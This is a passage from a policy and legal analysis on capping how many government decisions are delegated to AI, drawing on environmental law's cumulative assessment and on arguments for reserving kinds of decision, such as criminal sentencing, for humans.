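A government could derive the ceiling from how quickly it wants to be able to take decisions back. Assume, as before, that 200 cases a year keep an officer competent and that an officer working full time on cases can decide 440. When 55 agencies have automated, the cases left to humans give 2,305 officers enough practice to stay competent. Those officers could take over all 1,000,000 cases immediately. With 60 agencies automated, the remaining officers could decide about 906,000, and with 100, only 44,000. A government that wanted to be able to take all decisions back immediately would therefore set the ceiling at 55%. This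 calculation assumes officers can move between fields without retraining, so a real ceiling would probably have to be lower.

The government must also decide who may use the allowance. Suppose AI would prevent 300 errors a year at each of 50 agencies and 100 at each of the other 50. If all of them automated, AI would prevent 20,000 errors a year. Under a 60% ceiling, the number depends on how the government shares it out:

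| Rule | Who automates | Errors prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The first 60 agencies to apply | 8,000 to 16,000 |
| Proportional | Every agency, for 60% of its cases | 12,000 |
| By merit | The 60 agencies where AI prevents the most errors | 16,000 |
| Tradable | Every agency gets a permit for 6,000 cases, which it can sell | Up to 16,000, if agencies pay for accuracy |

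First come, first served is the easiest rule to run, but it gives an agency whose AI isn't ready a reason to adopt it anyway before the allowance runs out.

Proportional shares would keep 20 practising officers at every agency, so each field would still have people who know its rules. But two claimants with identical cases could be treated differently, with an officer deciding one case and a more accurate AI deciding the other.

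Sharing by merit prevents the most errors if the regulator knows how well each AI works. Most of that information would come from the agencies, which would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their AI's performance. The regulator would also have to decide whether accuracy is the only kind of merit, since some decisions may deserve a human judge for other reasons.

Tradable permits work reasonably well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Decisions differ much more. An officer might settle a parking fine in ten minutes but need two days for a disability claim, so the parking agency could keep its officers at little cost and sell its permit to the disability agency. Humans might end up deciding 400,000 of the simplest cases, which would satisfy the ceiling without preserving much human judgment. Separate ceilings for each field would prevent this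 but leave less to trade.

Even the best of these rules produces 4,000 fewer corrections a year than full automation, in exchange for whatever the ceiling protects.

### What Smuha would borrow

Smuha proposes that the EU borrow public oversight, independent monitoring and certain procedural rights from environmental law. Under the oversight proposal, a public body wanting to use AI in its decisions would first have to assess the effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights. It would publish the assessment and invite comments before designing or buying the system. If the project went ahead, the system would have to meet set standards, and the public could read the results of independent audits.

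Smuha models monitoring on the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes independent information on the environment. A similar body, new or existing, would track AI's long-term effects on particular interests of society. In the invented country, it could publish the three measures every year, which no authority there has to do now.

The procedural rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people access to environmental information, a say in decisions and a way to challenge them in court. Smuha would extend similar rights to AI, starting with systems used by public bodies, including those they buy from private companies. A newspaper could ask an agency for its figures without giving a reason, and a charity could sue if the agency skipped its assessment. Neither would need a claimant who had suffered harm.

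These rights still depend on somebody caring enough to use them. But one organised group might be enough, whereas individual reviews would need hundreds of thousands of requests a year.

However, none of the proposals includes a ceiling. A minister could publish the assessment, answer every comment and then approve the hundredth agency. Smuha also notes that many harms are not unique to AI and that rules for all technologies may sometimes work better. That applies here, because an agency could replace its officers with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, and a count limited to AI would not include that change.

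Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, proposes requiring AI developers to assess cumulative harm. Lu observes that one collection of personal data may reveal little about someone while a hundred reveal a lot, and finds that laws in the United States, the EU and Japan overlook certain harms or their cumulative effects. An advantage of placing the duty on developers is that a company that supplied 70 of the 100 agencies would know about all 70. But it would not know its rivals' sales and would have little incentive to report that its own were too high. Like Tisné's data bill, the assessments would also cover harm, in this case to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, which 100 accurate and fair systems might not cause.

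### One deployment at a time

Smuha objected that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act judged the risk of each system in isolation, without considering the effects of widespread use over time. The draft also gave citizens no right to complain to the authorities. The final Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, and its Article 27 adds a duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

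Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often. They must also identify whom it is likely to affect and how it might harm them, explain how humans will oversee it, and plan what to do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, Article 27 will not apply before December 2027.

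An agency can answer all these questions fully without knowing whether any other agency uses AI. The hundredth agency's assessment could be almost identical to the first's, and Article 27 allows organisations to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. This approach makes sense for protecting fundamental rights, because the risk to a claimant from a biased system doesn't depend much on how many other offices have bought one.

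The EU could adapt Article 27 to measure delegation by adding two questions to the form. Each agency would report how many cases humans judge before and after the change, and how many officers able to judge without AI it will keep. The authority would receive all 100 answers and could add them up, but it would need a new legal power to refuse an agency because of the total.

### How the method has fared in Europe

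Developers can avoid an assessment by dividing a large project into pieces that each fall below the size limit. In 1999 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Irish rules that required assessments of peat extraction only for areas of at least 50 hectares. The Commission had noted that no peat project in Ireland had undergone an assessment, although extraction was destroying valuable bogs. The Court held that a country may not set size limits that ignore the cumulative effect of projects. The 5% test in the invented country has the same weakness, because a ministry responsible for 8% of decisions could stay below the limit by automating them in two stages of 4%.

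From 2015 the Netherlands approved farms and roads partly because it expected later measures to reduce nitrogen pollution. Nitrogen from livestock and traffic settles on protected heaths and dunes, where it helps grasses crowd out rarer plants. If a project could significantly affect a protected site, EU law requires authorities to assess it in combination with other projects. They can normally approve it only if they are certain it will not harm the site. In May 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that the government could not rely on the expected reductions because they were not certain. The ruling put about 18,000 projects in doubt, and farmers blocked motorways with tractors that autumn.

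The Dutch case is evidence that a cumulative limit can stop projects when courts enforce it, and that enforcing it late is painful. By the same reasoning, the invented country would have to train more judges before approving a 61st agency, and could not rely on the promise of a future training programme.

The baselines people use to measure change tend to shift. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks they had known at the start of their careers as normal, and so failed to notice the full decline. Likewise, an assessor who started work when humans judged 40% of cases might see a fall to 39% as trivial. A law can prevent this by naming a fixed year for comparison, but only if someone recorded how many cases humans judged that year. Agencies that have not yet automated could start keeping such records now.

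Follow-up has often been weak. The EU's directive did not require anyone to monitor a project's significant harmful effects until it was amended in 2014, so serious errors in a developer's predictions could go undetected. An agency could similarly win approval by promising to test its officers every year and then stop after two years. The regulator could guard against this by granting approval for a limited period and renewing it only if the agency produced its test results.

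### The American retreat

In the United States, cumulative assessment has lost much of its legal support since 2025. On 29 May that year, the Supreme Court decided a case about a planned railway that would carry oil from the Uinta Basin in Utah. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that NEPA did not require the railway's regulator to consider the effects of upstream or downstream projects that were separate in time or place. All eight participating justices agreed on the result. The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an assessment should cover.

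The majority reasoned that an agency isn't legally responsible for effects it has no power to prevent. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that an agency needs to study only what it could act on. Assessments had also become very long. Paterson reports that one government study of the Keystone XL oil pipeline ran to 3,600 pages.

Paterson objects that agencies can now split up effects by legal authority, much as developers split up projects by size. In 2018 a judge ordered the State Department to study Keystone XL's greenhouse gas emissions together with those of another pipeline. Paterson thinks the new ruling would prevent such an order. An assessment can also be useful when the agency that prepares it has no power to act on it, because voters and legislators can read it.

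Paterson's objection matters for delegation because a benefits agency has no authority over the tax office. Under the Court's approach, it could ignore the tax office's AI, and every other agency could likewise ignore the AI used by the others. A body with power over all 100 agencies, such as a ministry or a parliamentary committee, would have to assess the cumulative effect of delegation.

The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, withdrew all its NEPA regulations in April 2025. It made the withdrawal final on 8 January in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), arguing that it had no authority to keep the regulations after President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind them. The definition of cumulative effects had already been dropped in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Scarlett (2025), the council's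 chairman, tells agencies in the guidance *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* that NEPA does not require them to analyse the effects of separate projects, though they may do so if it would help them decide.

Agencies have won most of the lawsuits since then, including more than 80% of the dozens of decisions that the law firm WilmerHale reviewed in *One Year After Seven County* (2026). One appeals court let the Forest Service assess a mine without adding the effects of a separate housing development, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). Another declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", according to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers.

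Duquesne University School of Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered* concludes that the Supreme Court narrowed cumulative assessment but did not abolish it. WilmerHale notes that agencies can still lose in court if they leave out obviously adjacent projects or skip the analysis altogether, but expects this risk to decline because many agencies' new procedures no longer require a separate analysis of cumulative effects.

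Congress has considered going further. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 (Bloomberg Government, *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate*, 2025). A version of that bill would have forbidden agencies to consider effects related to separate existing or future projects. The Senate approved a broader bill in November 2026 (CBS News, *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*). In early December Congress sent the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act to the president (White House, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026). Bookbinder's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) argued that the act's October version would subject fewer projects to NEPA and make what remained of the law unenforceable.

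This shows that a government can quickly abandon the practice of assessing projects together when the duty rests on regulations and slows projects that powerful people want. It does not show that the method is bad. A ceiling on delegation would also delay projects that save money, so it would be safer in a statute than in guidance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Judgment, unlike phosphorus, has no unit of measurement. If a parking fine and a child custody dispute each count as one decision, AI could take over every custody dispute while the national total barely changed. A government could instead weight decisions by the hours they take or by what is at stake. Hours are easy to record, but weighting by them would count a slow office's decisions more than an efficient one's. The stakes matter more, but people disagree about them.

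The people who supply the figures can also change them. An agency close to its ceiling could have officers sign the AI's decisions and report them as human ones. A farmer can't alter the phosphorus level in a lake by filling in a form differently, and an inspector can check the level by taking a sample. Test files with deliberate errors would expose some of this misreporting by agencies, but they would cost far more than sampling a lake.

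No one knows whether human judgment has a tipping point or how few practitioners a profession can survive with, whereas biologists can often estimate how much pollution a species tolerates. The 55% ceiling came from assumptions about caseloads, not from an observed collapse. Environmental authorities also sometimes act without an exact threshold, and the court in *Yahey* could intervene partly because the damage to the land was already plain. A loss of judgment, however, might stay hidden until a government tried to take decisions back, which is a reason to run the switch-off tests early.

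The most important difference is who the limit harms. When a council refuses a sixth farm, the farmer loses income and the people around the lake keep clean water. The claimants of a 61st agency would get less accurate decisions if a regulator refused it, and they would share the benefit of the limit with the whole country. If that agency approved urgent medical treatment and its AI would prevent 300 errors a year, it would be hard to justify refusing it because 60 less important agencies had applied first.

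## Reserving kinds of decision for humans

A national ceiling treats an agency that approves urgent medical treatment the same as one that collects parking fines. A government could instead create a reserved domain, meaning kinds of decision that only humans may take, however accurate machines become.

Suppose the invented country reserves criminal sentencing. A judge must then decide every sentence, even if no defendant asks for a judge. A defendant who expects the AI to be more lenient can't choose it. Proof that the AI makes fewer mistakes wouldn't change the rule, because the rule was never based on the AI's accuracy. Under a right to human review, by contrast, a human looks at a case only on request, and mainly to check whether the AI got it wrong. The ban in Article 22 of the GDPR is not a reserved domain, because a person can lift it by giving explicit consent.

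If the country reserved the work of ten of its 100 agencies for humans and the other 90 automated, 590 people would stay in practice, 500 of them in the ten reserved fields. The order in which agencies applied to automate would no longer matter, and the medical agency could adopt its AI.

### Rules that already keep machines out

Courts are the most familiar example. The EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024) allows AI to support judges but states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and is not binding by itself, and the Act's binding articles regulate AI in courts as high-risk without banning it. Italy went further in 2025 by requiring judges to interpret and apply the law, assess the facts and adopt any measures themselves, according to Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). Reserving the assessment of facts matters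 because a judge who received a finished account of them from an AI might have little left to decide. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, Italian judges may still use AI for auxiliary work, such as mapping case law.

Nuclear weapons are the gravest case. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political commitment with no means of verification, and it did not mention the warning systems a president would rely on to know whether an attack was under way.

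American states have acted mostly on health care. Under California's 2024 law, a finding of medical necessity "shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another competent professional (quoted in Proskauer, *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*). Iowa's looser law, in force since July 2026, allows an AI to do the first review of a treatment request but not to be the sole basis for refusing it, the National Law Review reports. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, find the same principle behind the insurance laws that six other states passed this year.

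Most of these laws reserve refusals for humans and let AI approve requests. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 8% of requests in 2024, so such a rule would have required humans to judge only that share. This protects patients well, but it preserves much less human judgment than a rule covering every request.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has restricted AI in psychotherapy since August 2025. A therapist may not let an AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

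An older US doctrine also limits who may act for the federal government. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Examples include commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and deciding criminal prosecutions. Congress was thinking of private contractors, so an agency that ran its own AI could argue that its employees still performed the function. Under the statute, advising officials does not normally count as such a function, so a contractor may recommend a decision that it could not make, and an AI could do the same.

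### Why it can matter who decides

The health laws mainly protect people from bad results, so the case for the Illinois law would weaken if AI therapists became safer than human ones. Reserving a kind of decision for humans however good machines become requires an argument that it matters who decides, apart from the results.

The best-known judicial version is the Israeli Supreme Court's *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009). In 2004, Israel's parliament authorised a company to run one prison for 800 inmates. The prison's director could isolate an inmate for up to 48 hours, and guards could use reasonable force. According to Medina's *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*, the government expected to improve living conditions and save about 350 million shekels over 25 years.

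Eight of the nine justices struck the law down. President Dorit Beinisch assumed for the sake of argument that nobody had proved inmates would fare worse in the private prison, but she held that it would violate their liberty more than a public prison even if their sentence and treatment were the same. In her view, the state may take away someone's liberty only for an essential public purpose, so it matters whether the body holding the prisoner acts for the public or for profit. Justice Edmond Levy, dissenting, thought the state had merely exchanged its powers for supervisory ones, and that the court should have waited to see how the prison worked.

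The ruling supports the general idea behind premise 4, that an arrangement can be objectionable even if nobody receives worse treatment. But much of its reasoning depends on the profit motive, which is absent when a ministry owns and runs the AI. One justice, Ayala Procaccia, relied more on the idea that organs of the state represent the people, an argument that would extend more easily to machines.

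Medina agrees with the outcome but would have based it on a constitutional ban on privatising "core" governmental powers instead of on prisoners' rights. That would also be the better basis for a reserved domain, because a limit on what the state may hand over does not depend on what an inmate wants, and he might well prefer the private prison for its better conditions.

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel have developed the fullest philosophical argument. Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, hold that private parties cannot carry out certain government decisions at all, even if they follow their instructions exactly. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out the later version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

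1. Some acts have their value only when the public performs them. Punishment, for example, condemns a wrong in the community's name.
2. Someone acts in the public's name only by deferring to the public's point of view instead of following their own.
3. Instructions always leave gaps, so officials need a shared practice in which they work out what the public interest requires. Politicians must be able to guide and change that practice.
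4. A contractor outside the practice can do the job competently, but the act remains the contractor's own.

In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) apply this to machines, arguing that a decision made in the public's name must be transparent and open to challenge and public participation. AI often fails these conditions, and they think better technology would not fix this because the cause is structural.

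*Against Privatization as Such* (2015) makes an argument closer to cumulative delegation than anything in the law of human review. It says that the effects of privatisation go beyond trains, forests and prisons "considered one service at a time", because a series of privatisations can also turn a political culture of shared responsibility into a fragmented one. A cost-benefit study of each service would miss this loss. If the same is true of AI, citizens could stop being responsible for what their state does even while every service improved.

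Volokh is not persuaded. He argues that people disagree so much that an official can act for them but never truly in their name. He also notes that Dorfman and Harel do not reject juries and independent agencies, even though these are not open to political guidance in the way their theory demands. And if the problem is that contractors escape public duties, he argues, a government can write those duties into the contract.

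Similar replies apply to AI. A parliament could publish the rules an AI follows and amend them a week later, which might give citizens more influence than they have over the discretion of 5,000 officers. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so a demand for transparency strict enough to exclude every AI might exclude juries too. Dorfman and Harel's argument is most convincing for acts that express condemnation, but even there, someone who thinks prisons exist only to deter crime need not accept it.

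### Four grounds for choosing a domain

A government could choose which kinds of decision to reserve for humans on at least four grounds. The first is *gravity*, or how badly a decision can affect a life. The second is *political authority*, the power to bind everyone or to use force in the public's name. The third is *preservation of skill*, because people need enough real cases to remain competent. The fourth is the *ability to take back* delegated powers, which depends on humans keeping the decisions through which they could end or change other delegations.

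These grounds support different choices:

| Decision | Gravity | Political authority | Preservation of skill | Ability to take back powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing | High | High, because it condemns in the public's name | Moderate; judges practise weighing evidence and character | Low; other court rulings matter more |
| Tax assessment | Usually low | Low once parliament has set the rules | Moderate; someone must be able to check the AI | Moderate; the state needs revenue to replace a failed system |
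| Medical triage | High | Low for one patient, higher for the rules of priority | High; staff must cope when the AI is down | Low |
| Drafting laws | High, across many people | High | High | High; many delegations can end only through a new law |

The seriousness of a decision is the most intuitive reason to reserve it for humans, but an unreliable one. Mistakes in serious decisions do more harm, which strengthens the case for using whoever decides better, human or AI. Suppose nurses who sort emergency patients overlook 15 serious cases in every 10,000 and an AI overlooks ten. Reserving triage for nurses would then leave five more patients in danger for every 10,000 sorted.

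Huq argues, in discussing military drones, that requiring a human makes a power slower and more expensive to use, so a state may use it less. This is an advantage when the power is to kill or imprison, but a disadvantage when it is to treat a patient or pay a benefit. The gravity of a decision is therefore a much better reason to reserve it for humans when it imposes a serious burden, especially if it is irreversible, like a nuclear launch, than when it helps someone.

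On this approach, sentencing is a good candidate because it is a grave decision and an exercise of political authority. Tax assessment is a poor candidate because most assessments apply settled rules to figures, and officers who judged a random sample could keep enough skill to check the AI. Triage needs people who can take over during a power cut, but regular drills and a share of routine cases could keep them ready without excluding AI from the rest. The rules of priority, such as whether a hospital should favour younger patients, are a political question that humans could reserve while leaving the sorting to the AI.

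Drafting laws has the strongest claim to be reserved for humans on all four grounds, but "drafting" is too broad a category. An AI can number the clauses and find conflicts with older statutes without taking much judgment away from legislators, but it takes a great deal when it proposes the aims, compromises and penalties. A parliament could reserve those choices for humans, along with every decision to delegate a new power or renew an existing delegation.

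Keeping the ability to take powers back from AI is probably the best reason to start with when reserving decisions for humans. It requires reserving few decisions, and even people who see no value in human judgment for its own sake have reason to want a way out if an AI fails. But it can't justify reserving most sentencing. The argument for that has to rest on grounds of political authority or the use of force, which are more open to dispute.

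### When a human only signs

Suppose an AI reads a case file, summarises the evidence, proposes four years in prison and drafts the reasons. The judge finds the draft persuasive and signs it. She has complied with a rule that reserves sentencing for humans, although the AI did most of the weighing. If every court worked this way, the country would lose the human judgment that the rule exists to protect, even though every judge complied with it.

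The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes. Existing laws leave room for human review to become a formality. Illinois lets an AI write a treatment plan as long as the therapist reviews and approves it. A Utah law that takes effect in January 2027 is stricter about insurers. It requires a professional who refuses treatment to use independent judgment not dictated by the AI's recommendation, but a signature would not show whether the professional had done so. Washington will make insurers report how many requests they refused with AI's help, according to Silverboard and colleagues. Those reports are useful, but they don't show whether a person or the AI weighed each case.

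One remedy is to have the judge decide first, like the officers in the random sample, and record a provisional sentence and her main reasons before she sees the AI's proposal. Auditors could then compare her first answer with her final one. If she and the AI disagree in 20 of 100 cases and she switches to its answer in 19, the AI has effectively decided nearly every case in which it mattered who decided. She may have been right to switch each time, so auditors would need to read her files before concluding that she had stopped judging.

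The law could also make deferring to the AI harder than disagreeing with it, by requiring the judge to give written reasons only when she replaces her own answer with the AI's.

Deciding first doesn't help a judge if the AI has already chosen which facts she sees. A second remedy would be to let the AI search for precedents, check calculations and point out evidence she had overlooked, but not propose a sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a milder approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Huq discusses, holding that a computer-generated risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. A judge can satisfy that test by listing other factors, even if the score convinced her.

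Limits on advice also withhold help that might improve the decision, which will be harder to defend as the advice gets better. Showing a judge the AI's proposal after she has recorded her own answer loses less accuracy than never showing it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a human made a decision. *The right to human decision* predicts that hybrid decision-makers, which combine humans and AI, will make this harder. A judge who uses AI to translate a witness statement is clearly still deciding the case. It is less clear that a human is deciding when a judge who can't read 4,000 pages of evidence in time relies on an AI to pick out 40 of them, or when two humans and an AI each have a vote on a panel.

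A law could reserve particular tasks for people instead of relying on the word "human". In sentencing, these might be hearing the defendant, choosing between the main accounts of the facts, deciding the sentence and giving the reasons. A court of appeal could question the judge about her reasons without the AI present. The mixed panel would fail this test whenever the AI cast the deciding vote. The judge with 40 pages might pass if she knew how the AI had selected them and had sampled the rest. Borderline cases would remain, as they already do when a judge relies heavily on a clerk.

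### Exceptions that add up

Legislators can shrink a reserved domain through a series of small exceptions. Delaware's legislature decided in April 2026 that no AI may hold a licence as a doctor or nurse. Utah, meanwhile, is running a pilot in which AI renews certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a human deciding each time. The pilot may be sensible, since a patient who has taken the same pill for ten years gains little from waiting for a signature. But if it succeeds, the next proposal might cover small changes of dose, and the one after that new prescriptions for common illnesses.

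Suppose the invented country reserves 100,000 sentencing decisions a year for judges, and parliament then grants exceptions one at a time, each giving AI 5% of the cases judges still decide. After ten exceptions, judges decide about 60,000 cases a year. Each exception looks minor compared with the last. This is the same pattern as with the 100 agencies, except that here parliament makes the changes.

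Setting a minimum share of cases for humans to decide would stop the series of exceptions. If the law required humans to decide at least 80% of the original cases, parliament could grant four of these exceptions, leaving about 81,000 cases, but not a fifth. The minimum must be a percentage of the original number, because a percentage of the remaining cases would require fewer human decisions after each exception. Like a national ceiling, it would also need separate limits for different kinds of case. Otherwise, judges could keep all the speeding cases and lose the murder cases.

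Sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date, can help too. If each exception lapsed after three years unless parliament renewed it, the AI's supporters would have to make their case again with evidence. Parliament could consider all the exceptions on the same day, so that members saw the total. A sunset clause on the reserved domain itself would weaken the protection, because the domain would lapse if a busy parliament failed to renew it.

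A determined parliament can repeal either device, and another level of government may override it. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance* reports that an executive order of December 2025 sought to pre-empt most state laws on AI. States continued to pass such laws in 2026. A constitution could protect a reserved domain more firmly, but it would also make a mistaken choice harder to correct.

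### The price in accuracy

Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, addresses the most serious drawback of reserving decisions for humans, which is that a human might decide worse than the machine. A claimant could use this right to get a bad system repaired. In its basic form, the right would entitle people to a machine that does not rely on flawed training data and meets its industry's usual performance standards. Huq leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would add. Huq also suggests that a machine could spare people on welfare some of the stigma they feel when dealing with officials.

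The right is a substitute for human review but not for reserving some kinds of decision for humans, because all 100 agencies could respect it while humans judged almost nothing.

Huq's position leaves some room for reserved domains. He accepts that human decisions can have benefits beyond the individual case, and that these might justify preferring humans in particular areas, depending on how other institutions work. For example, a machine-learning system needs a fully specified goal, while a human can apply an open-ended standard and help the law adapt. He denies that such benefits support a general individual right, but a reserved domain doesn't need one because it places a duty on the state.

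In 2020 Huq also thought that machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical component and would remain so for the foreseeable future. If so, humans would keep much of the work of courts without a rule reserving it for them. But that depends on the limits of what machines can do, and AI has improved enormously since then, so a government that wants people to keep sentencing offenders can't count on machines being bad at it.

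It would then have to justify the extra errors to the people who suffer them. Suppose human judges impose a clearly excessive sentence in 30 of every 1,000 cases and an AI would do so in 10. Reserving 100,000 sentences a year for human judges would mean 2,000 more people spending too long in prison. It is hard to tell any of them that they must serve extra months so that the decision can be made in the public's name.

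The insurance laws suggest a way to reduce that harm. They let a machine approve treatment but require a human to make any refusal. An AI could check every sentence after the judge had decided, and a second judge would have to reconsider any it flagged as much too harsh. If this corrected half of the excessive sentences, 15 in every 1,000 would remain, and 500 people would serve extra months because of the reserved domain, instead of 2,000. The check could not lengthen a sentence, so the power to punish would stay with humans.
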